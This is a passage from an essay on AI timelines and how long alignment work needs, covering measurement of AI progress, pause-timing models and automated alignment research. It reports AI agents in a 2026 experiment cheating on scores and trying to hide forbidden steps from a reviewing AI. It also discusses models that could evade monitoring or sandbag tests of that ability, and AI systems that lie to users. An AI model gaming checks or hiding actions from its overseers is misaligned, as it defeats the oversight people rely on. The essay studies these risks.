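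Equal growth in the horizon does not necessarily mean equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed that easier range by early 2025, so growth since then represents, if anything, more progress than growth by the same multiple did before.

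The measure may break down completely for very long tasks. Cotra points out that one person can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job with five others, but a team can divide a month's work and nearly always divides a year's. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and split a large project among the rest, so the group might handle projects of any length. She thinks this probably won't work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly could itself be a two-month task. But if it does work, AI could go from week-long tasks to very large projects without improving much on any single task, and forecasts based on the time horizon would put that change far too late.

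AI companies could help by testing tasks drawn from their own work, but outsiders see little of what happens there. The strongest models are often unreleased, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR saw. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing all of it would not have settled the matter. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledged that the world can't see what happens inside AI companies, and proposed that they publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. These figures would show outsiders whether a company is approaching a runaway acceleration, though comparing companies would require them all to count in the same way.

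### Pretraining loss as a speed gauge

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that does not run out of hard questions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that companies should compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then over *n* pieces

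loss = −(1 ÷ *n*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options each time. Better models have lower loss. Researchers can measure it before the company has finished training the model, and no model ever predicts text perfectly.

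Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Companies could follow such a rule without forecasting when danger will arrive, because when development may continue would depend on safety progress.

He also published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, measured on part of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in nine months as it would in more than five years at the old rate. A forecast made in January 2026 by extending the old trend would have been badly wrong, so even an overall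 trend that has held for years can break.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over much of that period, the time horizon of OpenAI's models on METR's revised tasks grew about 60-fold, from less than four minutes for GPT-4 to about three and a half hours for GPT-5. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress had come from post-training, which loss does not capture. Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

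Some of the apparent acceleration may also come from how it was measured. OpenAI used only a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that this had produced the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts it but does not rule it out. He also notes that companies break text into pieces differently, so their scores are hard to compare. He thinks it would still be useful to measure each company's progress against its own earlier models.

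Anthropic responded within two weeks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details.

The first drawback is that loss doesn't reflect the abilities that reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of abilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

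Companies could also cheat by changing how they train a model so that the loss looks worse without the model being weaker. Kaplan thinks this would cost almost nothing.

Finally, a limit on pretraining meant to give safety work more time could make the safety problem harder, because it would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning more likely to produce misaligned systems. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises on, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

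Kaplan would keep measuring loss but also track the finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also asked for other measurements, so the two proposals are closer than they sound. But the additional measures bring back the earlier problems. Testers run out of tasks that are hard enough for a finished model, estimates of the speed-up depend on judgment, and a model that can evade monitoring might also deliberately do badly on tests of that ability.

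### Yudkowsky's fire alarm argument

Better measurements help only if people act on them. In 2017, Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people would not act in time. He began with an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

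Yudkowsky concluded that people look at each other to decide whether a danger is real, and that nobody wants to be the one who panics. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that no event would give people a shared signal like this that human-level AI was close.

Yudkowsky did not expect experts to provide the signal either, because even inventors misjudge their own work. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. The panellists, who had been confident that human-level AI was far off, went quiet and then gave only two tentative answers.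 He thought experts would keep calling human-level AI distant until they could personally see how to build it, which might be very late. He argued that people who planned to wait for an unmistakable sign would wait too long, though none of this meant that human-level AI was near.

The warnings of 2026, including the attack by OpenAI's agents, the employees' statement and METR's report on Anthropic, test this argument. In a September essay, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the essay important.

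Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about the social side. No one in the industry is embarrassed anymore to say that AI may soon be dangerous, and experts such as Christiano now say publicly that they expect the danger within a year or so. The warnings have also had practical effects. OpenAI and Anthropic have published data they used to keep secret, and Altman has written that AI companies agreed to set safety standards under a White House accord.

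His practical prediction has held up better, since none of these warnings has made the leading companies stop together. But the reason seems different from the one he gave. Each student in the smoke experiment would have been safer leaving, regardless of what the others did. An AI company that stops alone may let a rival take the lead, so its leaders can believe the warning, say so in public and carry on. A stronger warning would not necessarily solve this problem of competition.

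Earlier warnings may also have made people slower to react. Some people who were told in 2023 that the time to stop was "now" have since seen three years pass without a catastrophe. People can keep responding to a building's fire alarm after some false alarms because leaving takes ten minutes and everyone has practised it. A worldwide halt to AI development would be far more expensive, and nobody has rehearsed one.

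Yudkowsky's argument would be impossible to refute if we said that any warning people failed to act on was not a fire alarm. A fairer test is whether some event leads governments or the leading companies to coordinate a stop before a catastrophe. That could still happen, and if the runway turns out to be ten years, the warnings of 2026 will look early.

### Acting early or watching more closely

Unpredictability is a reason to watch closely, since people who knew the date could simply plan for it. Whether watching is enough depends on how quickly they can respond. Suppose a warning sign appears a time *w* before the danger, people need a time *d* to notice it and agree on what it means, and slowing down takes a further time *a*. Watching then works only if

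*d* + *a* < *w*

In 2026, *d* was long for anyone outside the companies. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February, and the public learned of it nine months later, on November 22. Anthropic's acceleration began in late 2025, and METR reported it about a year later. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by a factor of between five and six in nine months.

Closer monitoring could greatly shorten this delay. OpenAI knew its own loss long before it told anyone, so a rule that made companies report it at once would cut *d* from months to days, at least for the raw figure. Outside evaluators already working inside a company would also need less time than METR's eleven weeks. Agreeing on what the figures mean would still take time, and an early warning does not reduce *a* if governments have no way to enforce a slowdown.

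Poor measurement also means a cautious limit has to apply early. Suppose regulators decided that a horizon of 40 hours was dangerous (an invented figure). Opus 4.6's central estimate was 12 hours, about 1.7 doublings, or six months at the current rate, below that limit. But the interval around that estimate ran to 66 hours, so regulators who wanted to be confident of staying below 40 would have had to stop development already. With a better test, they might have safely allowed those six months. AI companies that want to keep developing therefore have their own reason to support better measurement.

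Acting before any warning makes sense if *w* may be too short or if no warning would come. A misaligned system that hid its aims might give researchers nothing to measure. Wider uncertainty about timing also means a larger chance that dangerous AI arrives early. If two forecasters both expect it in three years, but one is sure to within six months and the other sees a 15% chance of it within a year, only the second has reason to worry about this year. The second probably also sees a larger chance that it will take decades, in which case a halt today would be much too early.

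The poor record of forecasts does not by itself justify stopping now, but it does count against any plan that relies on a date, including a plan to carry on until shortly before one. If takeoff is slow, good monitoring and a slowdown that governments have already prepared might be enough. But in the AI Futures Project's faster simulations, takeoff lasts only months, so a warning that reached governments as late as the 2026 warnings did could arrive after takeoff was over.

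## How much time safety work needs

Even two years' warning would be too little if the safety work needed ten. Forecasters have built models of the time left and can check their past predictions, but only a few people have estimated how much time the work needs. Most of their estimates are a sentence or two long, and they range from almost no time to several decades.

### What people have estimated

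In his 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky gave one of the longest estimates. He counted more than sixty years from the first proposals for artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and thought that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long, or upwards of thirty years, even by the very low standard that AI does not kill everyone. The comparison is loose because researchers spent much of those sixty years without computers fast enough to train large neural networks, and alignment researchers already have them. He also argued that people would get only one try, which is a reason to expect slow and careful work but doesn't show how many years it would take.

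In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, by mid-2027. The company gave the job to a new team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, and promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. To succeed, the team would have to convince other machine learning and safety researchers that it had solved the problem.

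OpenAI set the four-year goal partly based on how much time it thought it might have. In *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said the team wanted an ambitious but achievable goal that would still be useful if AI advanced very fast. After two years, he hoped to know which techniques to use, and after three, to have an AI system that could do alignment research. That system would help finish the work in the fourth year.

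OpenAI never gave the estimate a fair test. *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (Axios, 2024) reported that both leaders left in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and that the company moved the team's work to its other research groups. The same month, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had never delivered the 20%. Any estimate of the time needed assumes some level of effort, which a company can cut at any time. These events are not evidence about how hard alignment is.

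The "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for would come on top of whatever time is left anyway, and he doesn't claim it would solve alignment. Lifland's estimate of many years is for the stricter standard of high confidence, and it accounts for AI speeding up the research.

Other researchers think the work is mostly done. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes how Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress.

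The optimists have two main reasons. Models have learned much about human values from the text they train on, and in 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever do that. Companies have also improved their models in fairly small steps, so researchers can find failures in one version and fix them in the next. Garriga-Alonso thinks people can fail many times and recover, because no new model will be far enough ahead of the others to take control.

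Leike, who now leads an alignment team at Anthropic, objects that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because models are not yet really superhuman. Greenblatt expects many methods to stop working once models are superhuman. The attack on Hugging Face later in 2026 fits both views, since current methods failed to prevent it but people could recover and learn from it.

| Source | Time needed | What would count as success |
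|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in TIME, 2023 | Thirty years or more | AI does not kill everyone |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Four years | Other researchers are convinced |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Potentially decades | Critical alignment problems are solved and catastrophic risks mitigated |
| Dalrymple in Transformer, 2026 | None beyond current methods | No standard given, but a 5–8% chance of extinction remains |
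| Amodei, 2026 | One or two extra years | A much lower risk |
| Lifland, 2026 | Many years | High confidence in how to align superintelligence |

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Nobody knows how hard it is to make AI safe. If models absorb human values from text and keep them as they become more capable, most of the remaining work is engineering. If training tends to produce systems that only appear to share those values, and superhuman systems can hide the difference, current methods may all be inadequate. Today's models are poor evidence of which is true, because they would behave fairly well in either case.

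Scher and colleagues lean towards the harder possibility because companies have not solved much easier problems. People can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users. This is reasonable evidence, although companies may put up with some faults because fixing them would make a model less useful.

The standard of success matters as well. Suppose, purely for illustration, that research halves the remaining risk every *h* years. Cutting the risk by a factor of *R* then takes

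time needed = *h* × log₂ *R*

| Time to halve the risk | Four times safer | A thousand times safer | A million times safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 2½ years | 5 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 5 years | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |

Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, so making AI four times safer would cut that to about 6%. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told an interviewer that companies need to make AI "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. In the middle row, the same rate of progress is consistent with both Amodei's one or two years and Russell's standard. Different standards don't fully explain the different time estimates, though. Yudkowsky has the lowest standard in the earlier table and still expects the work to take decades, so he must think progress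 is much harder.

Nobody has measured *h* or knows whether research reduces the risk at a steady rate. The missing quantity is safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Capabilities researchers can train a model, test it and see within days whether a new method helped, but safety researchers can't release a dangerous system several times to count how often it causes a disaster. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

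The lack of a test also makes it hard to know when to stop. Leike told Filan that he worried more about systems that were "probably fine" than about systems everyone knew were misaligned. In his example, a company could earn a billion dollars a week by releasing such a system, but some experts are still worried. The company keeps waiting, week after week, while the tests remain inconclusive and the pressure to release it grows. Even a correct solution would take extra time to prove, and a company might run out of patience first.

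### Work that more people cannot speed up

Hiring more researchers would shorten safety work only to the extent that people can do the work side by side. If the work needs twenty years at the present level of effort, ten times as many researchers could finish it in two only if all of it could be divided among them.

*A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) illustrates this with a hypothetical research programme of 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 are parallel work, which people can split into five-year pieces and do at the same time. The other 100 are serial work, made up of four investigations that each take 25 years however many people join in, because each step depends on the one before.

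Forty people could finish everything in 25 years, with four on the long investigations and 36 on the rest. Four hundred people would finish the parallel part in five years and then have to wait another twenty. In general, the time needed can't be shorter than either

total work ÷ number of people

or the longest chain of steps that must follow one another.

Soares used the example to argue against researchers who defend work that advances capabilities by saying it advances alignment even more. If human-level AI were 26 years away, the programme would finish with a year to spare. Research that brought AI two years closer would then be disastrous, even if it completed all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

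He thinks that studying how existing models behave is mostly parallel, because many people can each examine something different, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is much more serial. It might even take a new generation of researchers, who learn a half-finished theory while young enough to see past it. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a question on the LessWrong forum, repeats two of his examples of serial work, Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry.

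One commenter on Soares's post objected that his examples came from mathematics and theory, and that engineers can divide their work much more easily, as rapid technological progress in wartime shows. Another replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Soares also invented the 25-year figure, and he had no way to measure the real one.

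OpenAI's 2023 plan was closer to the engineers' view. The company described alignment as "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and tried to recruit experts who had never worked on it. If that view is right, more money for safety research could achieve much of what a pause is meant to achieve. If Soares is right, extra money soon stops helping, and only more time would be enough.

### Planning for the median date

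There is a 50% chance that AI arrives before the median date in a forecast, so a research programme that finished on that date as planned would have a 50% chance of being too late. Soares's programme has only one year to spare, so its chance of being too late would be almost as high if the 26 years were a median.

In August 2026, Lifland's median date for the Automated Coder was January 2030, 41 months away, but he saw a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027, ten months away. A safety programme spread evenly over 41 months would be about a quarter finished by then. Four times as many people could have finished it in time if all the work could be done in parallel, but extra people would have made no difference if each step depended on the one before.

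By November, he and his colleagues thought the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Anyone who in August had planned for 2030 now probably had at least two years less than they had expected.

Planning all safety work around the earliest plausible date would not work either, because quick fixes for today's models may be of little use if AI is thirty years away. Theoretical work that takes 25 years would have to start soon to be ready by then. But if AI is one year away, that work is useless and only quick fixes are possible. With a forecast as wide as Lifland's was in August, it makes sense to have some people work on each.

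### Letting AI do the research

All the longer estimates could be too pessimistic if AI did most of the safety research. Leike's original plan was to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, which he thought could multiply its output by a hundred or a thousand.

He also thought that automation would help alignment more than capabilities, because far fewer people work on alignment. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 alignment researchers and 2,000 capabilities researchers, and each group gets 10,000 AI workers who are as good as people. The capabilities group would go from 20 times the size of the alignment group to about 1.2 times. But this works only if both groups get equal numbers of AI workers. Those workers run on chips, and OpenAI apparently did not deliver even the fifth of its chips that it had promised for alignment work.

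Leike's plan also needs AI to become good at alignment research before it becomes dangerous. People have to be able to trust the AI or check its work, and they need time to use it before somebody builds a much stronger system. Leike expected them to have at least a few months, because a large pretraining run takes that long.

Yudkowsky thought that any sensible person should panic on hearing that a company planned to have a future AI do its "alignment homework". Filan raised the problem with Leike in more detail. An AI that can find new alignment methods has to be creative, plan well and understand how systems become misaligned, and those abilities might make it dangerous. If people could already align such an AI, it isn't clear why they would still need it.

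Leike answered that the AI could do many small tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment. It would not need long-term goals for that, and people could judge each suggestion. Developers could also accept a less capable system if it was safer, since an AI that does alignment research doesn't have to compete with other companies' products.

### What the 2026 experiments found

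In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of this plan at Anthropic. They gave AI agents ten known failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

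The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a model was honest 40% of the time and training raised this to 70%, the share of the gap to 100% that training closed would be one half. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such shares. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve the model on every test. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate check rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

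For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model on an extra test the agents knew nothing about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The comparison favoured the agents, because only they could learn from failed attempts. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was luck.

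A smaller experiment was closer to the real plan, in which each AI helps align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the same ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases, an agent tried to hide a forbidden step from the AI system that reviewed its plans, but none of those methods reached the top three. This supports the reply that people can use the work of an imperfect system if they can check it. However, these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

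### Research that nobody can easily check

The experiment covered only failures that already had good tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the most important parts of alignment research lack such tests. Somebody has to decide whether a model's honesty in tests means it will be honest once it is powerful, and human judgment on such questions is often wrong. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that automated research could persuade people that a misaligned system is safe, even if no AI deliberately sabotages anything.

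They expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch than people's. Training rewards AI for work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI also makes mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test", revealing to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots because they had the same training.

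Shared assumptions can make evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false in a way that invalidates them all, the chance is at least one in 20. Even if every paper stated its own uncertainty correctly, a reader who treated the errors as independent would be far too confident in the overall conclusion.

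Other sciences have the same problem, but later experiments usually expose the mistakes. In alignment, researchers might discover a mistake by releasing a dangerous system. Garriga-Alonso would reply that people can survive many such mistakes. That seems right for today's models, but the argument becomes less convincing as models get closer to being able to take control.

One proposed remedy is to have two AI systems debate a claim, so that a person has to judge only the point that decides it. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but the person still has to make some hard judgments and then combine evidence whose errors may be related. Their case is mostly argument, and they have not measured whether AI's errors are harder to catch. They propose testing this by hiding errors in research papers and counting how many the reviewers detect.

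### How much faster AI could make it

Adding AI researchers runs into the same limit as adding people. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory, which no number of engineers could make twice as productive in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. AI researchers also need to avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

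The agents at Anthropic showed a small effect of this kind. When Chen and colleagues stopped them from reading one another's results on sycophancy, the agents achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement, down from 23.3%, though this was a single run.

Slow tests could be a bigger obstacle. Some failures may appear only when an AI has been working on its own for days. If each attempt took a week to test instead of half an hour, five agents would need 30 weeks to make 150 attempts. A company could run more agents at once, but they would then start each attempt with fewer earlier results to learn from. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, which are usually quicker to test. If they are right, AI could greatly reduce the time safety work needs but reduce the time left to do it even more.

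AI may also speed up the theoretical work that Soares thought would take decades. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports that Resolution, an AI safety company, had agents take a major piece of mathematics that bears on how models generalise from their training and turn it into a form that a computer can check. The agents produced about 600,000 lines in roughly a week for $135,000, and the company has already used the result to extend parts of the theory. They worked from a 112-page plan that closely followed existing research, so this is better evidence that AI can work through known steps quickly than that it can find the missing concepts. But if many of the steps in a 25-year investigation are like these, the investigation might take far less than 25 years.

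## How long a delay is worth, and when it should come

Even if safety research makes AI safer every year, waiting until hardly any risk is left may be too long. During a delay, people die whom advanced AI might have saved, and the world stays exposed to other dangers, such as wars and engineered pandemics. At some point, the safety gained from another year of research no longer justifies another year of these harms.

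### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tried to calculate how long a delay is worth and when it should come. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

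He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would have about 1,400. Let *p* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching then gives people more years on average if

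(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to each life, the limit would fall to 33%.

These limits are easy to misread because the comparison leaves out the option of launching later, which is what a pause means. A patient might accept a 50% chance of dying in surgery if the only alternative were no surgery, but still prefer to wait two years for a better surgeon if that were possible.

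### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model allows for waiting. Safety work lowers the risk at a yearly rate *r*, while people go on dying at a yearly rate *m*. Someone alive today benefits only if they live until the launch and the launch goes well. If the launch comes after *t* years, the chance of both is

e⁻ᵐᵗ × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is now the risk at the time of the launch. Another year of waiting shrinks the first factor by a share of about *m*. It also lowers the risk by about *r* × *p*, which raises the second factor by a share of about *r* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). So waiting is worth it as long as

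*r* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > *m*

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and *m* is 2.5%, the constant death rate that gives people 40 more years on average. If *r* is 0.2, the risk falls by about 18% in the first year, and the left side starts at 0.2, eight times the right. The two sides become equal after about seven and a half years, when the risk has fallen to 11%. By then about 17% of the people alive at the start have died. Even so, a person's chance of living to see a good launch has risen from 50% to 74%.

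This rule ignores the value of the years people live before the launch. Bostrom's appendix includes them and gives an exact formula:

wait = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m* + *r*) ÷ (*m* − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the risk today and *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. Because *m*₁ is so small, the two methods nearly agree:

| Yearly rate of safety progress (*r*) | Wait under the simple rule | Wait under Bostrom's formula | Risk at launch |
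|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | None | None | 50% |
| 0.2 | 7.5 years | 7.7 years | 11% |
| 1 | 3.0 years | 3.0 years | 2% |

The wait is longest when research progresses at a moderate rate. Fast progress soon makes the risk small enough to accept, while very slow progress reduces it too little to justify the deaths that occur during the wait. With these figures, the longest wait is a little over nine years, when *r* is between 0.08 and 0.09.

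Bostrom then changes what people care about. He lets them value distant years less, makes life after a successful launch twice as good, and makes people reluctant to gamble the years they already have. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommend these delays:

| Assumptions | Initial risk of 20% | Initial risk of 50% | Initial risk of 80% |
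|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of distance | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, and people dislike gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The initial risk makes more difference than any of these changes, and when it is 50% or more, the best delay is years long under all of them. Someone who accepts the paper's model and thinks the risk is that high should want a long delay, despite the paper's reputation for favouring speed.

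The 2.5% death rate also makes waiting look worse than it is. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of the world's eight billion people die each year. The rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but for the next decade it should stay well below 2.5%. With *m* at 0.8% and *r* at 0.2, the simple rule gives an optimal delay of almost 13 years instead of seven and a half. It also gives a delay above zero when *r* is only 0.02.

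The best date differs from person to person too. In this model, someone with ten years left has a death rate of about 10% a year. When *r* is 0.2, that person should want to wait only two years, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait more than nine. Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should launch sooner, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

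### Why Bostrom favours a short pause near the end

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress until AGI exists, because researchers can't study it before then. Once they have it, they can examine it and use it to help with the research. He assumes progress will then be very fast for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that as the easier problems run out.

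In an invented example, the risk is 50% when AGI becomes available. For the first six months of the pause, *r* is 2, and the risk falls to 18%. For the next year, *r* is 0.5, and the risk falls to 11%. Then *r* drops to 0.1, which brings the left side of the rule to about 1.3%. That is less than 2.5%, so the pause ends after 18 months.

In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause likewise lasts months or a few years and comes after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it fully. If people could also choose how fast to reach AGI, hurrying would often be best under his model. He sums up this combination of reaching AGI quickly and then pausing as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where AGI would otherwise arrive in five years, the best time to launch is after 1.3 years.

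The advice to hurry depends on two assumptions that nobody has tested. One is that a developer can hold a finished AGI safely while researchers study it, because in the model AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch. Lifland and colleagues worry about this period, when a misaligned system inside a company could shape its successors. If keeping the system carried a 10% yearly chance of catastrophe, that would have to be added to *m*, and the pause in the invented case would end after six months, with the risk still at 18%. Pausing earlier, with a system too weak to do such damage, would then make more sense.

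The other assumption is that every bit of research lowers the risk a little. If safety depends on a long chain of steps, as Soares thinks, the risk might barely change for decades and then drop sharply. Following the simple rule would then mean launching at once because nothing improves in the first year, which could be a mistake. If a breakthrough would cut the risk from 50% to 5%, waiting up to about 25 years for it would improve the average living person's chances of survival, even at a death rate of 2.5% a year. Each investigation in Soares's example takes about that long.

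Bostrom writes that the result does not by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Whose lives count, and how long they become

Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive now, an approach philosophers call person-affecting. He chose it deliberately and left the other approach, which also counts people who might live later, for work that "might never get done".

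The choice matters because *p* in the model is the expected share of people who die, so a 10% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of one person in ten. Many people would consider the first much worse, because it could end humanity as well as individual lives.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that even people alive today want things the model leaves out. He cares about future generations, and he doubts that many people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom does allow for love between relatives. His argument, which works only for relatives who already exist, is that its effects roughly cancel out, since grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake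 and grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents'.

Counting future generations changes the right side of the rule. For humanity as a whole, the danger in waiting is that something else destroys it first. Let *h* be the yearly chance of that. Waiting is then worth it as long as

*r* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > *h*

Using 0.1% as an invented value for *h*, and starting from a risk of 50% as before, the waits become much longer:

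| Who counts | *r* = 0.02 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today (*m* = 2.5%) | None | 7.5 years | 3 years |
| Both, with equal weight at the start | About 20 years | About 11 years | About 4 years |
| Humanity's whole future (*h* = 0.1%) | 118 years | 23 years | 6 years |

In the middle row, any wait from 15 to 25 years gives almost the same result when *r* is 0.02.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also asked how long humanity as a whole should wait, and was surprised how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. The rule gives a similar answer if other dangers are serious. With *h* at 1% and *r* at 0.2, the best time to launch is after about 12 years, when the risk is just under 5%. So people who care about the distant future should usually wait longer than people who care only about the present, but not necessarily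 until safety is nearly certain.

The result also depends on how much life a successful launch would add. Bostrom's formula gives these delays for people alive today, again from a starting risk of 50%:

| Average years left after success | *r* = 0.02 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 years | 13 years | 4.1 years |
| 200 | 6 years | 8.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 1,400 | None | 7.7 years | 3.0 years |

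Someone who expects better medicine but no cure for ageing should therefore be much more patient, above all when safety research is slow. So should someone who expects a cure without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts this, and says that if the rate of age-related decline fell by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years. But he does not estimate the probability of such a breakthrough, which leaves out a large part of the case for patience.

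### The case for pausing late

Like Bostrom, Amodei thinks a year of delay near the end is worth more than a year now. He asks what people would have done with a pause in 2023, when models were still too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

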